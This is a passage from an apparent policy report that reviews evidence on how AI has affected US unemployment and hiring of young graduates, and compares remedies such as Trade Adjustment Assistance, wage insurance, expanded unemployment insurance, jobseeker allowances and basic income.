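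The other method separates each group's hiring and job-loss rates into a lasting trend and a temporary cycle, then calculates the unemployment rate that the trends imply. By this estimate, the natural rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points, of which the two high-exposure groups contributed 0.17, though the margin of error is wide. Ahn and Carollo assumed that a typical cycle lasts three years, and more time than that has passed since late 2022. If employers were only hiring cautiously for those three and a half years, the method could count some of that caution as part of the lasting trend.

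Job-finding rates for people with high AI exposure and adoption began to recover in the first half of 2026. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may have been putting off hiring until they knew more about the economy and what AI could do. If so, part of the problem should go away without retraining or stimulus.

### Longer searches and missing first jobs

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed on November 9, similarly found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young people. They were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster than before.

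*Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed, found that young unemployed people were getting jobs in exposed occupations at rates that moved much like those for other occupations. The difference was in the number who went straight into exposed jobs from outside the labor force, as many graduates do. Among young people entering the most exposed third of occupations, the share who found work in their first month rather than becoming unemployed fell by more than 3 percentage points after November 2023.

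The disagreement arises partly because the studies cover different people. The government's household survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, not the one they want, so a computer science graduate who used to wait tables and can't get a programming job counts as an unemployed waiter. Kaymak's finding is about people who already had exposed jobs, whereas Atkinson and Yamco's is mostly about people trying to get their first. AI could be making it harder for both groups to get such jobs.

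Borovičková and Macaluso found only a modest fall in job-finding among new entrants, compared with people who had lost or quit jobs. But they studied entrants who were already unemployed, so they would miss graduates who would once have gone straight from college to an office job and now stay out of the labor force.

If many graduates were doing that, a wider count of joblessness should show it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among them did not jump compared with previous summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this wider rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.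 This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring, but it can't rule out that more graduates were taking jobs in shops and restaurants, because the survey counts them as employed.

Experienced workers may also have trouble once they lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and older were having the most trouble, and their job searches took about five weeks longer. This is compatible with steady employment among older workers overall, since few of them are losing their jobs.

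Long job searches extend beyond exposed occupations. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, but that in most age and education groups, the share of unemployed people who have been searching for at least six months is higher than before the pandemic. People with four-year degrees are still less likely than others to be among these long-term searchers, though the gap is shrinking. Some of that change predates AI. In Business Journal Daily's *job advantage for college grads shrinks economic adviser says*, Kaymak says that young graduates' advantage in leaving unemployment began to erode in about 2000.

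### Young workers in payroll records

The largest estimates come from payroll records. In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers at firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

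The best reason to suspect AI is that the job losses depend on how people use it. The researchers used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, by about 10% for each standard-deviation increase in this kind of use. Employment held steady or grew in jobs where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

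However, exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level, relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points, which reversed the boom and left it about 17 points below the 2018–19 level. Possible explanations for the 17-point drop include AI, remote work and the pandemic's disruption of education.

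A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. In the American Community Survey, employment of young workers grew by 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. The gap in the payroll records is 13.2 points. ADP's clients are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. The study also follows a fixed set of firms, so it misses young people hired by new businesses. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to the whole country.

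### Explanations other than AI

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that higher interest rates and an aging group of young workers can account for the payroll figures. They also doubt that AI could have reduced employment so quickly. Almost half of the decline in employment for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI had then been selling other companies access to the model behind ChatGPT for only three months, and it did not release a corporate version of ChatGPT until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had also been falling roughly in parallel, whereas AI should have hurt juniors more.

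This is persuasive about the first year, but much less so about the years since. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, and by then many more firms were using AI. A long hiring slump would keep shrinking the youngest group, but it would not explain why occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI did worst.

The decline may also have started before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Frank and colleagues (2026), who found that conditions in AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating by then. If the same causes continued afterwards, comparing exposed and unexposed jobs since 2022 would overstate AI's effect.

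Ahn and Carollo cite a 2025 study by the Budget Lab at Yale that found no relationship between AI exposure and recent changes in employment or unemployment. They also cite a St. Louis Fed article from the same year that found some evidence that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations. Such disagreement would be expected if the effect were close to the smallest that the data can detect.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured workers' exposure to AI partly by how people actually use Claude. By this measure, AI covers about 75% of a computer programmer's work and none of a cook's. The study compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure, and found no systematic difference in how the two groups' unemployment had changed since late 2022.

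By their own estimate, though, they could not have detected a difference smaller than about 1 percentage point. They could rule out a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6%. But they would probably have missed an extra rise of 0.6 points, which is about what Ahn and Carollo found in a group of similar size, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

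Massenkoff and McCrory also found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers. Like Iscenko and Curto Millet, who work at Google, they work for a company that sells AI and might prefer reassuring answers. But their results on young workers agree with those of the Dallas Fed, which does not sell AI.

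### Whether there is a productivity boom

Cook's warning about interest rates concerned a productivity boom in which unemployment rose. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate, reported in Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in that quarter was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That is faster than the 1.5% of the 2010s but well short of the roughly 3% of the boom that began in 1995. Unemployment is also falling, so what Cook worried about has not happened.

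The productivity figure also limits how many workers automation can have displaced. Productivity growth is 0.6 percentage points above its 2010s rate. Displacing about 1 million workers a year would add that much if they all found new jobs of average productivity. The real number of displaced workers is probably lower, because AI also raises output in the jobs people keep. It could be higher only if productivity growth would otherwise have slowed, or if many displaced workers ended up in much less productive jobs or none.

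Labor's share of income is the figure that best fits an explanation based on automation. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation lowers this share and can cause a slump if the owners of capital don't spend what they gain. But the share also falls when prices rise faster than pay, which may be happening now, with inflation near 4%. Profits from the AI boom could lower it too, even if no firm had replaced any workers. Owners are also spending at the moment. Axios attributed the upward revision in growth to consumer spending and business investment in AI.

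### How large the effect could be

National unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points between November 2022 and May 2026. Converting each study's result into points of national unemployment gives a rough idea of how much of that rise AI could explain.

| Study | Possible effect of AI on national unemployment |
|---|---|
| Atkinson and Yamco, young workers only | at most 0.1 points |
| Ahn and Carollo, from the spread of job-finding chances | 0.09 to 0.14 |
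| Ahn and Carollo, from trends in hiring and job loss | about 0.17 |
| Borovičková and Macaluso | at most about 0.23 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | probably less than 0.25 |

Atkinson and Yamco calculated their figure by assuming that every missing young worker in an exposed occupation had become unemployed. The figure for Borovičková and Macaluso is a third of the 0.7-point rise, although their data cover slightly different months. The figure for Massenkoff and McCrory is the 1-point difference they could have detected, multiplied by the share of workers in their exposed group, which is a quarter.

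An effect of 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points would equal about 170,000 to 425,000 people, or 2% to 6% of those now unemployed. All four teams used the same household survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Most of their data end by mid-2026, so they provide little evidence about the newest AI systems.

All of these studies compare exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they don't capture effects that AI has on both groups. The true effect on unemployment is larger than estimated if displaced clerks compete for jobs in shops, and smaller if data-center construction is creating work for electricians and truck drivers. In the second case, AI could even be lowering unemployment for now. The estimates also leave out people who took worse jobs or accepted lower pay.

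Even at the top of this range, AI would so far have had little effect on interest rates. Under the simple policy rule used earlier to illustrate the mistakes of the 1970s, a central bank that overlooked a 0.2-point rise in the natural rate of unemployment would get inflation of about 2.4% instead of 2%. The estimates of the natural rate that Kugler cited already ranged from 4.1% to about 5%, a gap more than four times as large as that rise.

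## Targeted help for displaced workers or general unemployment insurance

Suppose AI accounts for as many as 425,000 of the 6.9 million unemployed Americans. The government could afford to help that many people generously, but it would first have to identify them. Neil knows that he lost his job to billing software, but an official handling his claim would have to rely on his word, and perhaps his employer's. The government could instead improve unemployment insurance for everyone who loses work, whatever the cause, including Ruth, whose employer ran short of customers.

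### Why displaced workers might need separate help

Ruth may only need money until customers return and her employer calls her back. Neil's old job is gone, and he would earn less elsewhere. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Chicago Fed, points out that people who stay with an employer learn things that are worth less to other employers, such as its procedures and product lines. If Neil spent ten years learning which furniture shops dispute their invoices, other firms may not pay him for that knowledge. Six months of benefits would cover some of his bills, but he would still have to accept lower pay or change occupations afterward.

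Everyone who buys the furniture may also gain a little from a lower price, while Neil loses $67,000 or more in future earnings. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that a government that cut tariffs could tax the people who gained, compensate those who lost, and leave nobody worse off. President Kennedy used the same idea to win support for lower tariffs, saying that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from the Washington research group Equitable Growth, covers the history of the program that resulted.

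Compensation may also make people less likely to oppose the change. A study cited by Equitable Growth found that in the 2004 election, voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The difference was larger in places where the government had rejected a greater share of the workers who applied for aid.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Kennedy's program, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), ran from 1962 to 2022. It paid for retraining and extended workers' unemployment benefits while they trained, eventually for up to three years. To qualify, workers or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator then checked whether the employer had lost sales to imports, moved production abroad, or depended on another firm that had (Hyman, Kovak and Leive 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*). Investigators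 could subpoena company records but still needed a lot of judgment to separate the effects of imports from those of new machinery. Over the life of the program, they approved about 61% of petitions.

The figures behind that average varied widely. The original law required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and officials approved none of the 26 petitions filed in the first six years. Congress loosened the rule in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration applied the rule more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. The reasons for layoffs are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so whether a worker passed the test of cause depended heavily on who was applying it.

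Even in its more generous years, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) missed most of the people it was meant to help. Imports from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. In 2021 it spent $441 million on 21,286 participants, or about $20,700 each. Congress let it lapse in 2022 amid wider disputes over trade policy, and since then it has helped only people who had already qualified.

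AI would make the test of cause harder to apply. TAA approved whole plants, so one investigation could cover everyone laid off there. Hyman and his coauthors' data include 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, or roughly 75 per firm. If software replaces one clerk at each of 75 furniture makers, the government would need 75 investigations to reach the same number of people. There is no layoff to investigate if employers stop replacing clerks who leave, as the slow hiring in exposed occupations suggests they may be doing.

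The Century Foundation, a progressive research group, proposed extending TAA to automation using an official list of affected occupations. A list would be quicker than an investigation. But if billing clerks were on it, Ruth might qualify even though no software had replaced her, while a shop assistant who lost a job opening to Neil would not. Equitable Growth recommends accepting such mistakes because TAA's administrators spent too much effort trying to exclude ineligible workers. But the more readily a government accepts them, the closer it comes to insuring everyone.

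### Whether the training worked

The best-known evaluation of TAA found discouraging results for the people the program did reach. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance but not joined TAA. After four years, participants had almost caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Including the program's cost, the estimated net loss to society was $53,802 per participant.

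Two problems probably made TAA look worse than it was. Participants had lost their jobs shortly before the 2008 recession, and many finished two or three years of training just as employers stopped hiring, whereas people in the comparison group had started looking for work while jobs were still plentiful. The two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. For example, people who already have a job offer are less likely to sign up for two years of classes.

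*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) avoids the second problem by comparing workers whose TAA petitions went to different investigators. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, and workers were assigned to them largely by chance. Suppose lenient investigators approve 70% of petitions and strict ones 50%. If workers assigned to lenient investigators later earn $10,000 more on average, the 20-percentage-point difference in approvals must account for it, so approval raises earnings by about $50,000 per worker (10,000/0.2).

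Those figures are invented, but $50,000 is close to the net gain per worker that Hyman found when he followed about 300,000 workers for ten years. They gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training. A third of the net gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas of high unemployment, training also made people more likely to change industries and move to another local labor market.

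The method measures the benefit only for borderline cases, which a strict investigator would have rejected and a lenient one approved. The gains also faded, and by the tenth year people who had trained earned no more per year than people who hadn't. This happened only in states where training was short, and Hyman suspected that the skills taught there had become obsolete. AI could make skills obsolete faster. He estimated, as a lower bound, that the program returned between 0 and 9.1% a year on its costs. That is much better than a loss of $53,802 per person, though at the low end the program would only break even.

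Randomized trials of sector-based training have produced more consistent results. These programs train people for jobs that local employers are trying to fill, in fields such as health care and information technology, and often help with practical problems such as transport. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials that offered places by lottery and found that training raised earnings by roughly 12 to 34%. Much of the gain came from moving people into better-paid occupations.

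These results may not apply to Neil. Most participants had low-wage jobs or none, whereas he is trying to return to a decent salary. The programs also screened applicants before the lottery, so the trials can't show what would happen if a government enrolled every displaced clerk. And the training works by filling vacancies, which are scarce in a slump.

### Wage insurance

Retraining makes less sense for someone close to retirement. From 2009, displaced workers aged 50 or over who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) could take any job that paid up to $50,000 a year, and the government would pay them half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A 52-year-old who had earned $48,000 and took a job paying $36,000 would get an extra $6,000 a year, until the payments reached the program's limit of $10,000 in total.

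For those two years the new job is worth up to $42,000 a year to him, so he has reason to search harder and accept a job sooner. He might also settle for a worse job than he could have found by waiting. But long unemployment tends to lower the pay people are offered, so waiting could leave him worse off.

To find out which effect was larger, Hyman and colleagues compared workers just above the age cutoff with workers just below it, who should otherwise have had similar prospects. But disability benefit rules also become more generous at 50, which could draw people out of work. To account for this, they subtracted the difference between the same two age groups at firms whose TAA petitions had failed.

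Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this advantage disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than people just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. The researchers found no sign that eligible workers had accepted lower pay, and the effects were similar in areas with high and low unemployment.

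The average recipient of wage insurance claimed only about $5,600 in subsidies, and extra taxes and savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) used records from Virginia to compare wage insurance with TAA's training, and found that the two might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance is the better value for people aged about 50.

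The effects of greatly expanding the program are less clear. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new claims for unemployment benefits were eligible for it. In a larger program, some of the jobs that former clerks got sooner would otherwise have gone to other applicants. In a Canadian experiment, a more generous subsidy had only modest effects, partly because people had to find full-time work within 26 weeks to qualify, and many couldn't.

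Wage insurance bases payments on how much less a person earns in a new job than in the old one, so it directs money to people with large losses without having to establish whether imports, software or a slump caused them. A government that uses it therefore has less need to choose between targeted and general help.

The economist Robert Litan has proposed versions of this idea since the 1980s, some of them for many more workers than TAA covered. In 2026, he proposed a plan to protect workers from disruption by AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. At TAA's average payment of $5,600, wage insurance might cost roughly $2.4 billion a year for 425,000 claimants, or $5.6 billion for a million, before subtracting any savings on unemployment benefits. These are small sums for the federal government, but they would grow quickly if AI pushed down wages across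 whole occupations.

### The case for unemployment insurance

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the case against designing a program around AI at all. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how many people AI will displace or which people they will be.
2. A program for particular workers could therefore help the wrong ones.
3. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state and covers job losses in any industry.
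4. So governments should repair it before the next shock, whatever that turns out to be.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them, which the column uses as its example of a bad guess. The work is now more popular than ever. A government that had believed him might have spent years subsidizing new careers for people who didn't need them. Helping young workers now could also be a mistake if AI mainly displaces people in mid-career.

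Uncertainty is a strong argument against limiting help to a fixed list of occupations, but a weaker one against retraining or wage insurance that anyone can use after losing a job. The column also overrates the existing system, although it acknowledges that the system needs modernizing.

There are better reasons to prefer general insurance. People in less exposed occupations account for much of the recent slowdown in job-finding, and a program for workers displaced by AI would leave them out even if it identified every displaced worker correctly. A targeted program could also be unfair. Equitable Growth notes that it would be perverse to give a well-paid programmer displaced by AI much more help than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. In 1973, President Nixon proposed phasing out Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in favor of better benefits for all the unemployed, but Congress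 expanded TAA the following year.

### Gaps in coverage, pay and duration

The present unemployment insurance system would do little for many of the people it is supposed to insure. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost three-quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits. Some were confused about the rules, and a complicated application put others off. Freelancers and gig workers usually can't claim benefits, because payroll taxes on employers fund them. About 16.5 million people were self-employed in 2025, including independent contractors.

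Benefits also vary greatly between states. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Florida pays at most $275 a week.

That comes to about $1,190 a month. Ruth needs $2,100 a month for rent and other costs, so in Florida she would be about $910 short each month. Her $2,400 in savings would last a little over two and a half months, and her benefits would end a few days later. With the $1,500 a month in benefits assumed earlier, her savings lasted four months.

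Time limits on benefits do the most harm to people who take the longest to find work. The table shows how many people would still be unemployed when their benefits ended, at the usual job-finding rate of 27% a month and at the 9% assumed earlier for displaced clerks.

| Length of benefits | Still unemployed if 27% find work each month | Still unemployed if 9% do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 42% | 77% |
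| 26 weeks | 15% | 57% |
| 52 weeks | 2% | 32% |

These figures assume that a person's chances of finding work stay the same throughout the search. Those chances often get worse, so more people would run out of benefits than the table shows. Twenty-six weeks of benefits is enough for most people in an ordinary job market, but more than half of the clerks would run out before finding work.

Longer and larger benefits might also lead people to put off taking a job. Solon and Gramm warn in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that expanding the safety net could idle millions of workers. But research cited by Equitable Growth found little such effect in California from 2000 to 2020. Extra time can also help people find work that suits them. After North Carolina cut the amount and duration of its benefits in 2013, people ended up in jobs that paid less and matched their skills less well.

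Many families face problems beyond the lost wage. Edwards (2026), who proposes a separate program for the long-term unemployed, considers health insurance the main obstacle. Americans who were insured through an employer can usually keep the plan for a while after losing the job, but they have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. A benefit that covers the rent may leave nothing for the premium.

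### Automatic triggers

People take longer to find work in a recession, so benefits should last longer too. Congress has voted for temporary extensions nine times, and people could run out of benefits while it debated them. An automatic trigger would extend benefits as soon as unemployment passed a set level. It would also support total spending without anyone having to decide whether the unemployment was cyclical or structural.

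The United States has had such a program, Extended Benefits, since 1970. It adds 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, but it has played little part in most recessions because its triggers work badly. The standard trigger depends on the share of insured workers who are receiving benefits, so a state that makes benefits hard to get is less likely to qualify. That share must also be at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The extra weeks can therefore end once unemployment stops rising, even if it stays high, as it could after lasting displacement by AI.

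In October 2026, Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers, and pay benefits for 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Its sponsor, Ron Wyden, presented it as preparation for job losses from AI. The higher minimum standards could help Neil at any time, but the 52-week extension is designed for a severe recession. In the earlier example of mismatch, 12.6% of the displaced clerks were unemployed while the national rate was 5.4%. Unless the clerks were concentrated in a few states, an 8.5% trigger would not extend their benefits. A trigger based on how many people were exhausting their benefits would respond to a mismatch as well as to a slump.

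Even with a good trigger, unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of the spending lost in a recession. If unemployment rose by one percentage point, or 1.7 million people, and half of them received $1,500 a month, the payments would total about $15 billion a year. That's roughly 0.05% of GDP, a twentieth of the loss that Bivens thought an AI bust might cause. Unemployment insurance protects the people who receive it, but the government would still need lower interest rates or other spending to restore demand.

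### If the jobs don't come back

Unemployment insurance that lasts 26 or even 52 weeks is designed for people who will have a job to go to afterwards. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues that if AI makes whole industries obsolete, people can't just wait for the market to improve or find similar work elsewhere.

A reader of The Argument took this further by imagining an AI that could do any job for less than it costs to feed and house a person. People would run out of benefits with no work to find, so the government would have to remove the time limit. It would also drop the requirement to apply for jobs every week, since applying would be pointless. Lifelong support would then depend on how a person's last job had ended, and a student who had never been hired would get nothing. Removing that condition too would leave a universal basic income.

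The argument is sound if work disappears, but until then the conditions on benefits make sense. Half of unemployed workers find a new job within three months, according to a 2026 column in the Miami Herald. While that remains true, it is reasonable to require people to look for work, and most of them need help only for a limited time. If searches took longer, a government could extend benefits without dropping the search requirement.

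Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* suggests preparing for both brief and lasting unemployment from AI. If the rise in unemployment is brief, governments should insure people's incomes and help them move to new work. If joblessness is widespread and persistent, they should guarantee incomes and worry less about getting people into jobs. For the first case, Marinescu proposes an AI Adjustment Insurance, with longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. That would bring back Trade Adjustment Assistance's problem of proving why people lost their jobs, unless the government offered the same help to everyone who lost one.

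### A graduate without a first job

Suppose Maya finished a business degree in May and has spent six months applying for office jobs. Firms that used to hire ten graduates a year now hire six and give the rest of the work to AI. No employer has laid her off, and she can't prove that she would have gotten one of the four jobs that went to AI.

A program like TAA would have no layoff to investigate if the job a worker expected to get was never created. Wage insurance would pay her nothing either, because it makes up part of the gap between an old wage and a new one. If she takes a café job for $24,000 after expecting to earn $45,000 in an office, she earns $21,000 a year less than she had hoped, but she has no previous office wage to insure.

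Unemployment insurance usually requires earnings spread over about a year, which excludes most new graduates. A graduate who waited tables in college might have earned enough to qualify in some states, but she probably wouldn't qualify if she quit to look for office work. Extending benefits to 52 weeks wouldn't help graduates who don't qualify.

Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* describes a jobseeker's allowance as a modest weekly benefit for people who are looking for work but don't qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance, including those entering the labor market. At $250 a week for 26 weeks, the allowance would pay each person up to $6,500. About 2.75 million people a year finish college or go straight from high school into the labor market. If one in ten of them claimed the full amount, it would cost about $1.8 billion a year,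 not counting the self-employed and others who would also be eligible.

Some of that money would go to graduates who were about to find work anyway, or whose parents could easily support them. Congress could reduce this by making people wait a few weeks before claiming. It has widened coverage quickly before, when it temporarily extended benefits to self-employed and gig workers during the pandemic. The share of unemployed people receiving benefits then rose to as much as 88% nationally, but was only 25% in Florida.

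Maya may also be a better candidate for sector-based training than Neil. She doesn't need to have lost a job to enroll, and several of the programs in the trials were designed for young adults, although most participants did not have degrees. If local hospitals were short of technicians, she could train as one while the allowance covered some of her rent. If employers had stopped hiring because they had too few customers, stimulus would help her more than a course. She would receive the allowance whatever the cause of her unemployment.

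## Structural responses through income, ownership, taxes and public jobs

A jobseeker's allowance helps Maya, the graduate without a first job, only if there is eventually a job for her. If AI leaves too few jobs, or jobs that pay too little to live on, she will need another source of income. Some people want to give everyone an equal payment or a share of the companies that own the machines. Others want to make people cheaper to hire, shorten the working week, strengthen unions, or have the government create jobs itself.

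### Equal payments to everyone

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult, with or without a job. An AI dividend is a similar payment that the government funds from AI profits. Either payment would support Neil, the clerk whose employer replaced him with software, if machines made his labor almost worthless. Both could also raise total spending if the people who paid for them would otherwise have saved much of the money. They would do little about the mismatch between workers and jobs, except that Neil could afford to spend longer retraining.

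Paying $1,000 a month to about 265 million adults would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of GDP. The net cost is smaller, because a manager who receives $12,000 a year and pays $12,000 more in tax neither gains nor loses. But the government would still have to raise tax rates to collect that money, which may discourage work or investment.

AI might eventually make a basic income affordable. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models an economy where automation creates no new kinds of jobs. If the government took about 15% of the profits from AI, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation to fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP. If it took a third, three times would be enough. Strong competition between AI companies raises the threshold because lower prices pass more of the benefit to customers and leave less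 profit to tax.

Capita's *The New Commons* argues that the public deserves a dividend because companies trained AI on public data and rely on infrastructure that taxpayers helped fund. This is a reason to give the public some of the money, but not necessarily in equal amounts. According to the Ford School at the University of Michigan, the economist Betsey Stevenson has proposed a "digital dividend" that would direct the money to people with low and middle incomes.

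### Cash trials and Alaska's dividend

The best-known American trial, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In the latest version of the study, people who got the larger payment earned about $2,000 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments, or about 17 cents less for each extra dollar they received. The 2024 version, quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, found that they worked about 1.3 hours less per week and that their labor force participation was 2 percentage points lower. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

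Other trials had more favorable results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reviewed 30 randomized trials and found that payments raised the employment rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, found no appreciable effect on work, along with less poverty and hardship. But only four of the 30 trials paid 500 people or more. A trial with 100 recipients and a comparison group of 100 could easily miss a 10-point fall in employment, so the larger trial is better evidence of a small reduction in work.

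Even that reduction is too small to support a Hoover Institution argument that a basic income introduced when factory jobs began disappearing would have kept millions of people at home and prevented the later growth in service jobs. If a lifelong payment had the same effect as the three-year one, most of those people would still have looked for work.

Alaska's dividend is permanent but much smaller. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal amount each year from a fund built on oil revenue. In recent decades the payment has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a mix of other states whose job markets had been similar. It found that employment did not fall, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have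 worked less while others found jobs created by residents' spending at local businesses.

Neither result shows what would happen in a world with little paid work. In the large trial, 58% of participants already had jobs, according to the Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, and the rest lived near employers who were hiring. Donors funded the trial, so nobody's taxes rose, and 1,000 recipients were too few to change wages or rents. Alaska's dividend is too small to live on. If machines did most of the work, it would matter much less whether cash kept people from taking jobs than whether voters kept funding the payments and how people spent their time.

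### Shares in the machines

The government could own shares in companies instead of taxing their profits every year. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that AI companies transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a government-run investment fund. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, warns that such a fund would require many hard choices. The Hoover Institution notes that Norway built its fund from oil revenue and Canada's pension fund invests contributions from workers and employers, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners.

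The payments would be small at first. If the fund held half of three companies worth $1 trillion each and paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $60 billion annually, or about $175 per American. To pay every adult $1,000 a month at the same rate, it would need about $80 trillion, more than two and a half times GDP.

Under another version, universal basic capital, each person gets an equal stake directly. Widespread ownership would protect people whose labor was losing value, because their investment income would rise as wages fell, but they would need to own a lot. If workers held a quarter of all shares and automation moved $4 of every $100 of income from wages to profits, they would lose $4 in pay and get back $1 as owners.

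A fund that held only AI companies would also be risky. If the AI boom ended in a bust, the dividend would shrink just as people were losing their jobs. The gains from AI might also go mostly to companies that use it, such as Neil's old employer. A fund that owned a little of every large company would avoid both problems, and starting it early would give it time to grow.

### Sperling's case for full employment

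Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks these plans have the wrong goal. Sperling (2026), in *On AI: It's Full Employment, Stupid!*, agrees that the government should tax and share any great concentration of wealth from AI. But he has four objections to sharing it through equal payments of cash or stock:

1. They underrate the dignity, purpose and social connection that people get from work.
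2. They overlook how much workers need full employment to get higher wages and a share of productivity gains.
3. They would probably use up money that could create jobs to replace those lost to AI.
4. They miss the chance to create good jobs in care, education and other services that the country lacks.

To support the first objection, Sperling cites the damage that long unemployment does to health, marriages and life expectancy. But unemployed people have also lost their wages, so this doesn't show that they would do badly on a generous basic income. A trial in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh is better evidence. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, offered some refugees paid work and gave others the same money without work. Work improved people's mental well-being, while the money alone did not, and two-thirds of those with work said they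 would do it for free. However, people in a camp have little else to do, and Maya might find purpose outside paid work.

The second objection is persuasive while employers still need people. When unemployment is low, Maya can turn down a poor offer because she expects another soon. A basic income would also let her turn it down, but it wouldn't make employers compete to hire her.

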